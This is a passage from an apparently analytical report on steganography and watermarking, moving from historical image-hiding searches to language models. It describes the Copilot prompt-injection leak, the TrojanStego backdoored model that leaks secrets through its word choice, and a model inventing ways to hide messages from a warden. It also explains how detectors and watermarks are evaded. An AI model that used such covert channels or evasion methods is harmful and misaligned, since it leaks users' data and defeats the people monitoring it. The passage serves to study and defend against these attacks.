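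Their method relied on a side effect of the hiding programs then in use. A JPEG file stores a picture as a long list of whole numbers, and the programs wrote the message into the last binary digits of those numbers. This turns some twos into threes and some threes into twos. Suppose a picture contains 1,000 twos and 600 threes. An encrypted message has about as many zeros as ones, so if it fills all these digits, the picture ends up with about 800 of each. A program called Stegdetect looked for such pairs of numbers whose counts were suspiciously close.

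Stegdetect flagged about 17,000 pictures, 15,000 of them as possible products of a program called JPHide. Some innocent pictures also have even pairs, so Provos and Honeyman needed proof. They wrote a second program that tried passwords from a large dictionary on each suspected JPHide picture, and ran it on about 60 university computers. To check that it worked, they mixed in pictures with messages and passwords they knew. The program cracked those pictures but found no genuine messages.

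In *Hide and Seek*, Provos and Honeyman (2003) extended the search to a million images from Usenet, an older network of discussion groups. They used a dictionary of 1.8 million words and phrases and up to 230 computers, and again found no hidden messages.

A null result like this can set an upper limit on how common hidden messages were. In the 2001 tests, Stegdetect caught between 40% and 85% of JPHide messages, and an older study had found that nearly a quarter of people's passwords were easy to guess. If both figures applied to eBay, each hidden message had at least about a one in ten chance of being found (0.4 × 0.25). If the pictures had contained 30 JPHide messages, the chance of missing all of them would have been about 4% (0.9³⁰). The search is therefore good evidence that fewer than one eBay picture in 67,000 carried such a message. The limit is rough because the 40% figure comes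 from high-quality photographs taken with a single camera, and many eBay pictures were of much lower quality.

The password step was necessary because Stegdetect flagged so many pictures. If there had been 30 hidden messages and Stegdetect had caught 12, those 12 would have been among about 17,000 flagged pictures.

Provos and Honeyman considered three explanations for finding no hidden messages. People might not be using steganography much on the internet, they might be using programs that Stegdetect could not recognise, or they might all be choosing strong passwords. Provos and Honeyman thought the first was the most likely, because some people in any large group of users would have picked a common program and a weak password.

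This argument is good for the general public but weak for trained spies. An intelligence service can give all its agents the same custom program and long passwords. The Russian agents had both, and the eBay search would probably have missed pictures like theirs. The search also covered only two places on the internet and could not have found documents on a memory card like Lodin's. It refuted the idea that auction sites were full of secret messages from careless users, but did not show how much careful users were sending elsewhere.

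### Demonstrations with language models

The evidence about language models is newer and comes mostly from researchers who attacked systems to show a weakness. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. The attacker sends the victim an email with instructions for Copilot. When the victim asks for a summary of the email, Copilot follows the instructions, looks up private information in other messages and puts it into a link as invisible characters. Clicking the link sends the information to the attacker. Rehberger used the method to obtain sales figures and a login code from test accounts.

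Rehberger reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2024, and by July the demonstration no longer worked because Copilot had stopped displaying such links. Microsoft did not explain exactly what it had changed. According to Rehberger, an email could still influence Copilot's answers, so the fix blocked one way of leaking data but did not solve the problem of hostile instructions.

*TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that, unlike the Copilot attack, does not require the attacker to get instructions into the model's input. In this scenario, an attacker retrains an open model to leak secrets and publishes it as a useful tool for, say, answering emails. A company downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, where it processes confidential documents. The attacker only has to read what the company sends out, such as a reply to an innocent enquiry. The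 research was partly funded by the state criminal police of North Rhine-Westphalia in Germany, where Meier works.

The retrained model hides the secret in its choice of words. The vocabulary is split into two groups, much like Kirchenbauer's green and red lists, and each word stands for a 0 or a 1 depending on its group. Unlike Alice in the prisoners' story, the company does not know it is sending a message. It also does not need to run any unusual software, because the behaviour is in the model itself.

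Meier and colleagues tested two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 32-bit secrets, the size of a four-letter password. The table shows how often they recovered the whole secret from a single output. The test secrets had not appeared in training.

| Model | Prompts used in training | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 87.4% | 56.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 78.0% | 59.7% |

The 87% accuracy that Meier and colleagues report as their main result is for prompts the model was trained on, although they describe it as accuracy on new prompts. On new prompts, Llama got 97.1% of the bits right, but one wrong bit is enough to corrupt a password. An attacker who sees several outputs containing the same secret can take a majority vote on each bit. With three outputs, this raised the success rate to 100% for Llama and 97% for Ministral, again on training prompts.

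The attack has several weaknesses. The secret had a label in front of it, and surrounding it with a long unrelated text cut the share of correct bits from 96% to 71%, not far above the 50% an attacker would get by guessing. Retraining the model on about 1,500 ordinary examples stopped the attacker from recovering the secret exactly, and 7,000 examples removed the hidden behaviour entirely. Many companies retrain open models on their own data anyway, so some would remove the attack without knowing it was there.

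The altered models also wrote worse. On a test of following precise instructions, Llama's score fell by 19% and Ministral's by 55%. Human readers who knew that some outputs came from an altered model classified about 80% of single outputs correctly, helped by odd spelling and capitalization. When they saw an altered and a normal output side by side, they identified the altered one 86% to 91% of the time. Meier and colleagues reply that real users would not be looking for anything suspicious, and that an attacker could train a model for a narrow task where it performs well. Both points are plausible, but the experiment did not test either.

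Current models can also invent their own hiding methods. In *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 to draw 50 pictures, each hiding a short message, and let it choose the method. Fable draws by writing code that specifies every shape, so it controls the exact position of each star and the height of each building. In 33 of the 50 pictures, it used heights to represent letters, most often in a city skyline at night.

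Kezin and colleagues then showed the finished pictures to a fresh copy of Fable, which had neither the code nor a description of the method. It read 39 of the 50 messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read 44, according to Dellinger's *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars* (2026). The five-picture difference is too small to show which model reads the messages better.

For an attacker, the advantage is that the sender and receiver do not have to agree on anything beforehand. This also makes the messages insecure, because a warden with a similar model can read them too, as Astra's result shows. But the warden has to ask the model to look for a hidden message. The researchers did this with both models and let them use programming tools to analyse the picture. Dellinger mentions a user who had to give both models strong hints before they found the message in one of the published examples.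 A company that has a model check every outgoing picture for viruses and nudity would not necessarily catch a sentence hidden in the picture's stars.

Experiments have shown that models can also hide messages in text. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) told three smaller commercial models to hide short messages in answers to everyday questions, and collected 7,200 answers. In 168 of them, the model meant to read the message failed, although a simple program could extract it. In 706 answers, the message was in a pattern that the instructions had not specified.

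The result also depended heavily on which model read the texts. Given the same 158 texts and instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. In another test, Tailor and colleagues raised Claude's score from 5 to 57 out of 72 by explaining how to extract the message. A security team that used the wrong model or the wrong instructions could therefore conclude that no channel existed when one was working well.

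Gemini's results need some caution too. When the researchers edited 58 texts to change one letter of the hidden message, Gemini returned the original message 44 times and the edited one four times. It apparently guessed the likely word from part of the evidence. Such guessing works for a message in plain English, but not for a password or an encrypted message, which has no likely word to guess.

### How common is misuse?

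Stegoloader infected real computers and Zheng stole real files, whereas the Copilot leak, TrojanStego and Fable's pictures harmed nobody. A sceptic can reasonably say that the threat from language models has so far existed mainly in laboratories, under conditions the researchers chose. Defenders answer that few cases would be known whether or not attacks were common, because successfully hidden messages go uncounted. Ten known cases would mean about twenty hidden messages if investigators learn of half of them, but about ten thousand if they learn of one in a thousand.

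The defenders' answer is correct, and it is a reason not to treat the small number of known cases as proof of safety. But it would be equally correct if there were no misuse at all, so it cannot show that the true number is large.

Better evidence comes from cases where investigators can see what a criminal does, however well the messages are hidden. Police seize computers, informants describe their methods, and analysts take malware apart. If criminals often used language models to hide messages, the software should turn up on some of those computers. This argument is weaker when the method leaves no software behind, as when a person writes hidden messages with an online chatbot. It is also weaker for altered models like TrojanStego, where the victim has the only suspicious file and believes it is a normal tool.

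Many criminals who could choose their tools freely were apparently satisfied with encryption that everyone could see. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service with about 60,000 users, and read more than 100 million messages, many of them about drug deals and some about murders. The service was not designed to look innocent, and having one of its phones was itself a reason for suspicion. Some criminals may have become more careful since such services collapsed.

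Hidden text is also likely to remain a specialised tool because it carries too little data to be of much use for stealing whole archives. The better methods hide about three bits per token, so stealing a gigabyte of documents would take about 2.7 billion tokens of text. About 220 uncompressed photographs would hold the same amount, and an ordinary encrypted upload would be simpler still.

Small secrets are easier to hide. A 256-bit encryption key fits into about 85 tokens, or a short paragraph, and may unlock everything the company has stored. An attacker who obtained the key through an ordinary reply to a customer could wait months before using it. By then the company might have deleted the email, and even if it had kept a copy, it would have no particular reason to examine it.

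## Can hidden messages in machine-written text be detected?

Whether a hidden message can be detected depends largely on how the sender hides it and how well the resulting text fits in with everything else the warden sees. Monitoring traffic for hidden messages relies on detection, which would defeat steganography used to evade censorship. If a data thief and a dissident use the same method, a detector that finds one's message also finds the other's.

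### Two definitions of security

Christian Cachin proposed the standard statistical definition in 1998. Let P(x) be the probability that an innocent sender writes the text x, and Q(x) the probability that the steganography software writes it. The KL divergence between the two is

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. If D is zero, the two probabilities are equal for every text, and the scheme is perfectly secure.

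If the divergence is zero, no detector can tell stegotexts from innocent texts. Any detector, whether a statistical test, a neural network or an experienced censor, in effect divides all possible texts into those it flags and those it lets through. Its chance of flagging a stegotext is the sum of Q(x) over the flagged texts, and its chance of flagging an innocent text is the sum of P(x) over the same texts. Zero divergence means that P and Q are equal, so the two sums are equal too. A detector that catches 30% of stegotexts then also flags 30% of innocent texts, and the warden could do just as well by flagging 30% of messages at random. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, draw the same conclusion for statistical tests, and Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, point out that it also applies to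 human readers.

In practice, the key is short enough that a warden with unlimited computing power could try every possibility. Like the standard for undetectable watermarks, the definition that Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn published in 2002 therefore considers only detectors that run in a feasible amount of time. It requires the difference

|Pr(flags a stegotext) − Pr(flags an innocent text)|

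to be negligible. This means that as the key gets longer, the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key's length. The warden may even choose the hidden message and must still be unable to tell whether a text contains it.

### How small differences add up

The difference between a detector's hit rate and its false-alarm rate is its *advantage*. If the divergence is small but not zero, a result called Pinsker's inequality limits the advantage:

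advantage ≤ √(D/2).

Here D is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With D = 0.02 for a single message, the advantage is at most √0.01 = 0.1. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of innocent messages can then catch at most 15% of stegotexts.

The divergences of independent messages add up. After 100 messages, D is 2 and the limit on a detector's advantage is 1. No detector can exceed 1 anyway, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

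This does not prove that the warden will succeed, but the warden can come close. Suppose that half of all innocent messages mention the weather and 60% of stegotexts do, a divergence of about 0.02 nats. The warden learns very little from one message. Over 100 messages, however, an innocent sender mentions the weather about 50 times and a user of steganography about 60 times. A warden who flags everyone with at least 56 mentions catches about 82% of the users and wrongly flags about 14% of the innocent senders. Song, Kong and You, in *The Study of Security in Steganography Based on K-L Divergence*, criticise Cachin's definition for this reason and propose a measure that accounts for sample size.

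Real methods differ widely in how well they protect against detection. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) measured several of them with the open model Llama-2-7b. One used arithmetic coding, a compression technique that narrows a range of numbers word by word, and had a divergence of about 0.0007 bits per token. A 128-bit message took about 36 tokens, for a total of about 0.017 nats, which limits any detector's advantage to about 0.09. Meteor, which rounds the model's probabilities more coarsely, had a divergence of 0.012 bits per token even in its better version. For a message of the same length, the limit is about 0.43. Actual detectors may do much worse than these limits.

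### How to reach zero divergence

Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, and the next bit of the encrypted message is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The sender's software can use a table like this one:

| Next bit | "grey" | "overcast" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

If the bit is 0, the software always writes "grey". If it is 1, it writes "overcast" four times out of five and "grey" otherwise. Overall, "grey" still appears 60% of the time. A table giving the probability of each pairing of bit and word is a *coupling* if its rows and columns add up to the required probabilities. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it follows a coupling of the encrypted message and the text.

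Many tables have the same totals. For example, the software could ignore the bit and write "grey" 60% of the time, which would be perfectly secure, but the word would carry no information about the bit. The information the word carries equals the entropy of the bit plus the entropy of the word, minus the entropy of the whole table. Since the first two are fixed, the table with the lowest entropy, called the *minimum entropy coupling*, carries the most information. The table above carries 0.61 bits per word on average.

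A receiver who sees "overcast" knows that the bit was 1, but after "grey" there is still a one in six chance that it was 1. iMEC, a method developed by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, tracks this uncertainty and chooses later words to resolve it, though some bits can still come out wrong. Finding the best table is too slow for large problems, so iMEC uses an approximation that keeps the totals exact and wastes at most one bit of entropy per table. In their tests with GPT-2 text, synthetic speech and small generated images, the measured divergence was no larger than the computer's rounding errors.

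Discop, which Jinyang Ding and colleagues published in 2023, avoids leftover doubt by making more use of the shared key. Both sides use the key to generate the same random number *r* between 0 and 1. A number below 0.6 stands for "grey" and a higher one for "overcast". To send a 0, the software uses *r* itself. To send a 1, it adds 0.5 to *r* and subtracts 1 if the result reaches 1. If *r* is 0.2, a 0 produces "grey" and a 1 shifts the number to 0.7, which produces "overcast", so the receiver can read the bit. If *r* is 0.05, the shifted number is 0.55, so both bits produce "grey" and the software must send the bit again at the next word. The shifted number is as random as the original, so each word keeps its probability.

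Such overlaps are common when one word is much more likely than the rest. With Llama-2-7b, the basic version of Discop used only 43% of the available entropy. A version that breaks each word choice into a series of two-way choices used 96%, but it was much slower.

The 2026 range-coding method treats the whole message as a single number. Suppose the message is the number 9 in a range from 0 to 16. "Grey" gets the part of the range below 9.6 and "overcast" gets the rest. Without a shift, ten of the sixteen possible messages (0 to 9) would produce "grey", giving it a probability of 62.5% instead of 60%. To prevent this, the software first shifts the number by a random distance derived from the key, wrapping around to the bottom of the range if it passes the top. A shift of 4 turns 9 into 13, so the next word is "overcast". The range then shrinks to the part between 9.6 and 16, and the software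 repeats this with a new shift until the range identifies a single message. The receiver, who knows all the shifts, undoes them in reverse order.

Yan and Murawaki compared the methods by hiding 128-bit messages in 1,000 texts each. These are the averages for Llama-2-7b, with the better versions of Meteor and Discop:

| Method | Divergence (bits per token) | Hidden bits per token | Entropy used | Speed (bits per second) |
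|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 0.0007 | 3.53 | 100% | 104 |
| Meteor | 0.0121 | 2.89 | 82% | 50 |
| iMEC | 0 | 2.48 | 72% | 10 |
| Discop | 0 | 3.33 | 96% | 26 |
| SparSamp | 0 | 3.38 | 98% | 326 |
| Range coding | 0 | 3.57 | about 100% | 146 |

Range coding hides only slightly more data than SparSamp and is slower with this model. It matters to a warden because a sender no longer has to give up any capacity to reach zero divergence. However, it requires the sender and receiver to agree on the message length in advance.

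### Where the proofs stop helping

The proofs compare stegotexts only with the model's own output, but a warden compares them with what people normally send. The warden's advantage in telling stegotexts from real traffic is at most the difference between real traffic and the model's output plus the difference between the model's output and the stegotexts. Zero divergence between stegotexts and the model's output removes only the second difference, so a warden may still detect stegotexts if the model's output differs from real traffic.

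Better mathematics cannot remove this problem entirely. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that a sender needs some assumptions about where innocent messages come from. Its method requires the sender to know only how many preceding symbols can influence the next one. But human writing has no obvious such limit, since the last chapter of a novel can depend on the first. The assumption that the warden expects machine-written text is now quite realistic for product descriptions or customer service emails, but much less so for letters between old friends.

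Even where machine-written text is normal, a censor may notice text that doesn't make sense. In one of Yan and Murawaki's examples, the model OPT-1.3b continued a sentence about what the writer does in their free time with "flat screen, planner style arrangement cards". The same model's ordinary output can be just as odd, so the proof holds, but a censor might well block both. The software also stopped as soon as it had hidden the message, and some examples break off mid-sentence. A careful sender could use a better model and let it finish the sentence, though the text would then usually hide less data per word.

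The proofs also take the prompt as given, so they do not cover whether the resulting text suits the sender, the recipient or the occasion. A gardening tip in perfect English is suspicious if it comes from someone who has no garden and normally writes in Persian.

Making the payload look random is easier, because good encryption does this. But if the sender adds a standard file header to the encrypted data, the first bits are predictable, which can distort the word choices in iMEC. Range coding tolerates this because its shifts randomise the number anyway, but it needs fresh shifts for every message. If the sender repeats a message with the same key, prompt and sequence of shifts, the software writes the same text again, which a warden can easily notice.

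In practice, the sender and receiver often fail to compute identical probabilities or to split the text into the same tokens. These failures garble the hidden message without exposing it, but fixing them can make it easier to detect. According to Yan and colleagues, no method yet solves the token problem while guaranteeing recovery, leaving the text's distribution unchanged and requiring little computation. A sender who cares most about delivery may therefore accept a small change in the distribution, which a warden can exploit over many messages.

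The hardest of these conditions to meet are those about what the warden expects to see, because the sender can fix the encryption and test the software on both computers but cannot control how everyone else writes.

### What trained detectors find

Trained detectors can find messages when the hiding method changes the text. In 2025, Yan and Murawaki compared four ways of handling the token problem, each combined with arithmetic coding. For each of three models, they generated 22,000 stegotexts with 128-bit messages. They trained a detector on 17,600 of these texts and an equal number of ordinary texts from the same model. The detector was a version of BERT, a small language model often used to classify text.

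At two to three hidden bits per token, the detector was 76.6% accurate against Yan and Murawaki's own method with Llama-2-7b in English. Its accuracy was 86.5% with Swallow-7b in Japanese but only 59.7% with Qwen2.5-7b in Chinese, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It was 93.6% accurate with Llama against a cruder remedy, which discards every token that is also the beginning of another. Yan and Murawaki's method was the hardest of the four to detect with every model, but a warden would still do substantially better than guessing in English and Japanese.

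The detector may have used more than the hidden message, however. When the Llama texts held three to four bits per token instead of two to three, the average divergence fell from 0.070 to 0.031, yet the detector's accuracy rose from 76.6% to 84.6%. If accuracy depended only on divergence, it should have fallen too. One possible clue is length, because the same 128 bits fit into a shorter text when each token carries more.

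In their 2026 experiment, Yan and Murawaki paired each stegotext with an ordinary text of exactly the same length. They generated 5,000 pairs with each of GPT-2, OPT-1.3b and Llama-2-7b, and trained three detectors, one using BERT and two using versions of a related model, RoBERTa. The detectors were between 47.7% and 52.6% accurate against range coding, and the results for SparSamp were similar. Three human judges also did no better than chance, with accuracies between 46.6% and 50.6%.

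These results agree with the proof, but only in the case it already covers, because the ordinary texts came from the same model and prompts. They do not show that the messages would go unnoticed among human emails. The 2025 and 2026 results are compatible because a detector can find traces of an imperfect method, but not of one that leaves the model's choices unchanged, as long as the ordinary texts used for comparison come from the same model and prompts.

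Most published detectors are also older and weaker than the models that now write the text. Yan and colleagues reviewed 60 detection methods and found only five that can use large language models. A better detector might catch more messages from methods with a small divergence, but it would still fail against a perfectly secure method if the proof's conditions all held.

Detecting hidden data in images depends heavily on the detector's training, even when the traces are strong. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors on twelve ways of hiding pictures or text in images. It reports F1 scores, which are close to 1 only if a detector catches nearly all altered images and nearly all its alarms are correct. On one large image collection, the best two detectors, StegNet and SiaStegNet, averaged 0.996 and 0.997 for hidden pictures and about 0.97 for hidden text.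 They took about 1.5 milliseconds per image, so a platform could check every upload.

Those scores are for hiding methods and image collections that the detectors had seen in training. After training on a method called StegFormer, StegNet scored 0.98 on that method but between 0.01 and 0.06 on three others. StegNet's score on a method called DS fell from 0.99 to 0.03 when Sun and colleagues tested it on a different image collection. Some combinations transferred well, but a warden cannot know in advance which method the next sender will use. A sender who writes new software has a good chance of escaping a detector with an almost perfect test score.

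### Looking inside an altered model

A company that runs a language model on its own computers can examine the model as well as its text. This matters for attacks like TrojanStego, where an altered model leaks the secret. TrojanStego's encoding depends only on whether a token's number in the vocabulary is even or odd. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) showed that a simple classifier can learn this rule perfectly from examples.

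They then built a version that is harder to decode. A language model represents each token as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The attacker uses a secret random number to choose a plane through this space, and tokens on one side stand for 0 and tokens on the other stand for 1. The split is much harder for an analyst to work out without the random number. The models also tended to learn this scheme more easily. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a light form of retraining, the share of secrets transmitted without error rose from 17% to 30%.

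Comparing the text with the original model's output does not settle whether a model leaks, because honest retraining also changes how a model writes. Westphal and colleagues support this with a calculation in which a model hides ten bits per token with a divergence of only 0.026 nats. The calculation is too generous to the attacker because it assumes that the required word always has a probability of 0.3. Ten bits need 1,024 groups of words, and at most three words can have that probability at once. The general point does not depend on this figure, since the company has no exact standard for how an honestly retrained model should write.

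Westphal and colleagues therefore looked for the secret in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally before it chooses a word. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from those numbers. Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B each produced 1,000 outputs with different secrets, in response to prompts unlike those used in the retraining. The probes were up to 33% more accurate on the altered models than on the original ones. At the final layer of the altered models, they mostly predicted between 95% and 100% of the secret's coded bits. Ministral was harder to examine after full retraining.

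Probes for individual bits require the defender to know the attacker's code. A second type of probe targets only the secret itself, so it works without the code. In a hard test, Westphal and colleagues scrambled the secrets so that nobody could recover them from the text. Bit probes detected the altered model in three of eight cases, and the second type detected it in six.

This is a promising check for a company that has downloaded a model, because it has the activations and can usually obtain the original model for comparison. The company still has to guess what kind of secret the model might leak. Because the comparison was with untouched models, it is also unclear how often the probes would flag an honestly retrained one, and Westphal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might learn to train a model to evade them. A censor or mail provider that sees only the finished text cannot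 use the method, so it helps protect a company's data without exposing a dissident's email.

### When almost every message is innocent

Hidden messages are also rare in general traffic, so most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its error rates are low. If 100 of a million messages are stegotexts, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will find 95 stegotexts and raise 9,999 false alarms. Only 0.94% of its alarms will be correct.

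In most experiments, half of the texts contain a message, and 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. In the real traffic, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for even half of its alarms to be correct. A detector with a hit rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 23%, roughly the level of the 2025 result for Llama, would raise some 230,000 alarms in that traffic, of which 77 would be for stegotexts.

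A warden can do much better by counting alarms per sender. Suppose the million messages come from 50,000 accounts with 20 messages each, and five of these accounts send all 100 stegotexts. If the warden acts only after five alarms from one account, the 95% detector will almost certainly catch all five users, and it will wrongly accuse an innocent account in only about one in fifteen such searches.

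This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, which is often untrue. Someone who writes in an unusual style, or who regularly uses a chatbot to translate, may set off the detector every time. If the method has zero divergence and the traffic looks like the model's output, the detector flags stegotexts no more often than innocent messages, so counting alarms does not help.

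## Can covert messages be removed without removing lawful watermarks?

A warden who cannot tell which messages hide something can alter all of them. This avoids false alarms because the warden accuses nobody, but honest senders' messages also arrive changed.

In some channels, a censor can remove a covert message without changing the content that carries it, though this isn't possible with pictures or prose. *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (Perry, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) discusses a dictatorship that holds a copy of everyone's encryption key. Encryption programs mix random numbers into each message, so one sentence has many possible encrypted versions. A sender can encrypt a harmless sentence repeatedly until a secret calculation on the result gives the bit they want to send. The regime can remove that bit by decrypting every message and encrypting it again with new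 random numbers, which leaves the sentence unchanged.

### What each filter destroys

The simplest filter deletes invisible characters. It would have removed the web address from Turla's Instagram comment and the stolen data from Rehberger's Copilot links. It does not affect Claude's watermark, which according to Anthropic adds no hidden characters. But some invisible characters have legitimate uses. Persian text uses one to keep certain letters apart, and many emoji are made of several symbols joined by another invisible character. A filter that also replaced lookalike letters would erase one of the marks that Wei and colleagues designed for tracing training data.

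Saving a photograph again as a compressed JPEG changes many of the last binary digits of its pixels, which destroys a payload like Stegoloader's. Image watermarks should survive this, since the EU Code lists compression among the kinds of damage that companies must consider. Re-encoding therefore comes close to removing covert messages while keeping lawful watermarks. It causes a slight loss of detail, which matters little in a holiday picture but may matter in a medical scan, and it invalidates signed metadata. It does not remove a message in the visible content, such as the building heights in Fable's skylines, or a payload that the sender embedded with a robust watermarking method. This assessment is based on how the formats work, not on an experiment with such a filter.

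For text, the equivalent filter is a language model that paraphrases everything. Changing a single word is enough to garble the rest of a message hidden with Meteor. But paraphrasing does far more damage to the content than re-encoding does. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) reports that paraphrases were often poor in its preliminary tests, especially paraphrases of translations, which leave little choice of wording. No one could safely paraphrase a contract, a prescription or a computer program.

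Perry and colleagues argue that even a dictatorship has to be careful about distorting people's everyday messages, since people who notice may stop trusting the system or rebel. A company can alter its own outgoing mail more freely, but it still has to stand by what the altered mail says.

### Why rewriting weakens both

The 200-token text in the earlier example had 130 favoured words and a score of z = 4.24. If one list of favoured words applies to the whole text and a filter replaces half the words at random, about 65 favoured words remain. About 50 of the 100 new words are favoured by chance, for a total of 115. The score falls to 15/7.07 = 2.12, well below the threshold of 4. Lowering the threshold to 2 would detect this text, but it would also flag about one unmarked text in 44.

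The damage is worse in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' design, where the previous word determines the list. A word then counts as evidence only if both it and the word before it survive. About a quarter of the words meet this condition, so z falls to about 1.06.

A watermark can survive more editing in a longer text. With a single list, an 800-token text with the same share of favoured words still scores 4.24 after the filter has replaced half of them. Halving the surplus of favoured words quadruples the amount of text the detector needs.

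With very light editing, a company could disrupt a fragile hidden message while leaving most watermarks detectable. If the filter replaces only 5% of the words, the 200-token text still has a watermark score of about 4.03. A message hidden with a method like Meteor's would be readable only up to the first changed word, which on average leaves 19 words, or about 57 bits at three bits per word. The sender could respond by using a method that tolerates edits.

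### The argument that no watermark is safe

A watermark has to survive ordinary editing, and its designers would like it to survive deliberate attacks too. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark *strong* if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without making the text or image significantly worse. They prove that, under two assumptions, no such watermark exists.

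An attacker who wants to remove a watermark need not preserve the text's meaning. A student who wants to hide that a model wrote an essay can hand in any unmarked essay that would get the same grade. The argument assumes, first, that the attacker can judge whether a changed text is still as good an answer to the prompt. Second, it assumes that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough, and that enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

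The attacker changes a few words, keeps the new version if it is at least as good, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a random walk among good answers. After enough steps, the result no longer depends on the starting text. Because the attacker never used the watermark's key, the final text is no more related to the key than unmarked text is, and the detector flags it no more often than its false-positive rate. If that rate is 10%, the simplest version of their theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about 45%, because it covers only the better half of the model's answers. A more general version raises this to nearly 90%.

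If a prompt has only one good answer, the walk cannot move to another good answer, but the model also cannot embed a watermark, because that requires a choice between answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on news texts from Llama 2. A small model, T5, replaced short stretches of text, and other models checked the quality. The average watermark detection score fell from 6.24 to 1.63 for Kirchenbauer and colleagues' list-based watermark, and from 8.21 to 1.46 for Unigram, which uses one fixed list. GPT-4 rated the originals only slightly better than the altered texts. It rated all 40 texts that T5 generated by itself much worse than Llama 2's, so the attacker did not need a model that could write as well as Llama 2. A similar attack that repainted small patches of an image defeated two image watermarks.

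In the main reply, *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions. They changed texts up to 1,000 times and asked language models which of two originals each had come from. The models answered correctly in all 4,555 tests, so the walks had not removed all traces of the original texts. The quality checks were also unreliable, as the best automatic judge had an F1 score of only 77% against human judgements. On average, the attacks removed the watermark in 26% of cases, and in only 10% once people had checked that the quality was intact.

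This is good evidence that the attack works less well than the theorem suggests, but weaker evidence that watermarks are safe. A text can still be recognisable as a version of the original after its watermark is gone, as a translated novel is. The proof requires the walk's endpoint to be completely independent of its starting point, but an attacker only needs to bring the detector's score below the threshold.

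The theorem also has little bearing on a warden, because a warden who edits other people's letters has to preserve their meaning, whereas the student may change the essay's argument.

### How current watermarks survive paraphrase and translation

Recent tests of a single paraphrase are less favourable to watermarks than Harel-Canada and colleagues' results. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) measured how often a detector still finds SynthID after the paraphrase when it wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts.

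| Treatment | SynthID texts detected |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| Paraphrase | 35.1% |
| Translation into German | 1.6% |
| Translation into French | 1.9% |

The figures for translation are barely above the 1% that unmarked texts would produce, so almost nothing of the watermark was left.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) examined whether a court could rely on such marks. Paraphrasing erased every detected mark from Kirchenbauer's lists and Unigram, and 58 of 59 from SynthID. Even before paraphrasing, SynthID gave a clear positive in only about 20% of texts. This was the version in MarkLLM, a research toolkit, and a company's own detector may do better. The same paper cites 2025 measurements in which SynthID held up better, with detection rates of 49.8% after paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation. Different texts, tools and thresholds can produce such a spread,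 but in all these results the watermarks often went undetected after the text was paraphrased or translated.

*VOW* (2026) found that paraphrasing damages watermarks much more than replacing words with synonyms does. None of the watermarks it evaluated remained reliably detectable after paraphrasing, including paraphrasing by a recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, although the paraphrased texts mostly kept their meaning.

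Anthropic expects Claude's mark to survive light editing but not a rewrite that replaces every word. It adds that it is debatable whether such a text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person did the rewriting, but a text rewritten by another model is still AI-generated.

A paraphrasing filter would therefore remove most lawful text watermarks along with the fragile hidden messages. Tying watermarks to meaning can make them more durable. Schäfer and colleagues represent the preceding text and each candidate word as lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, that are similar when the meanings are similar. They use a secret key to turn these embeddings into a small bonus or penalty for each word. Since "grey" and "overcast" have similar embeddings, they get similar bonuses, and swapping one for the other removes little evidence of the watermark. In their tests, this method had the highest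 detection rates after translation and was competitive after paraphrasing.

### Hidden messages built to survive rewriting

Perry and colleagues used the same two ideas, favoured words and embeddings, to protect hidden messages. Their first method gives each bit of the message its own watermark key. The sender's software watermarks the text using only the keys for bits that are 1. The receiver tests the text for every key and records a 1 for each watermark found.

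This is robust but extremely slow, because the watermarks share the same words. For *n* bits, the text needs about

T = z²n² / (4(p − 0.5)²)

tokens, where *z* is the detection threshold and *p* is the share of favoured words while a key is in use. With three bits, a threshold of 2.17 and *p* = 0.5366, this comes to about 7,900 tokens. Doubling the number of bits requires more than four times the text. In tests with 12 texts, the message survived when an attacker shuffled words within sentences in up to 20% of the text, but recovery declined quickly once synonyms or paraphrases affected more than 5%.

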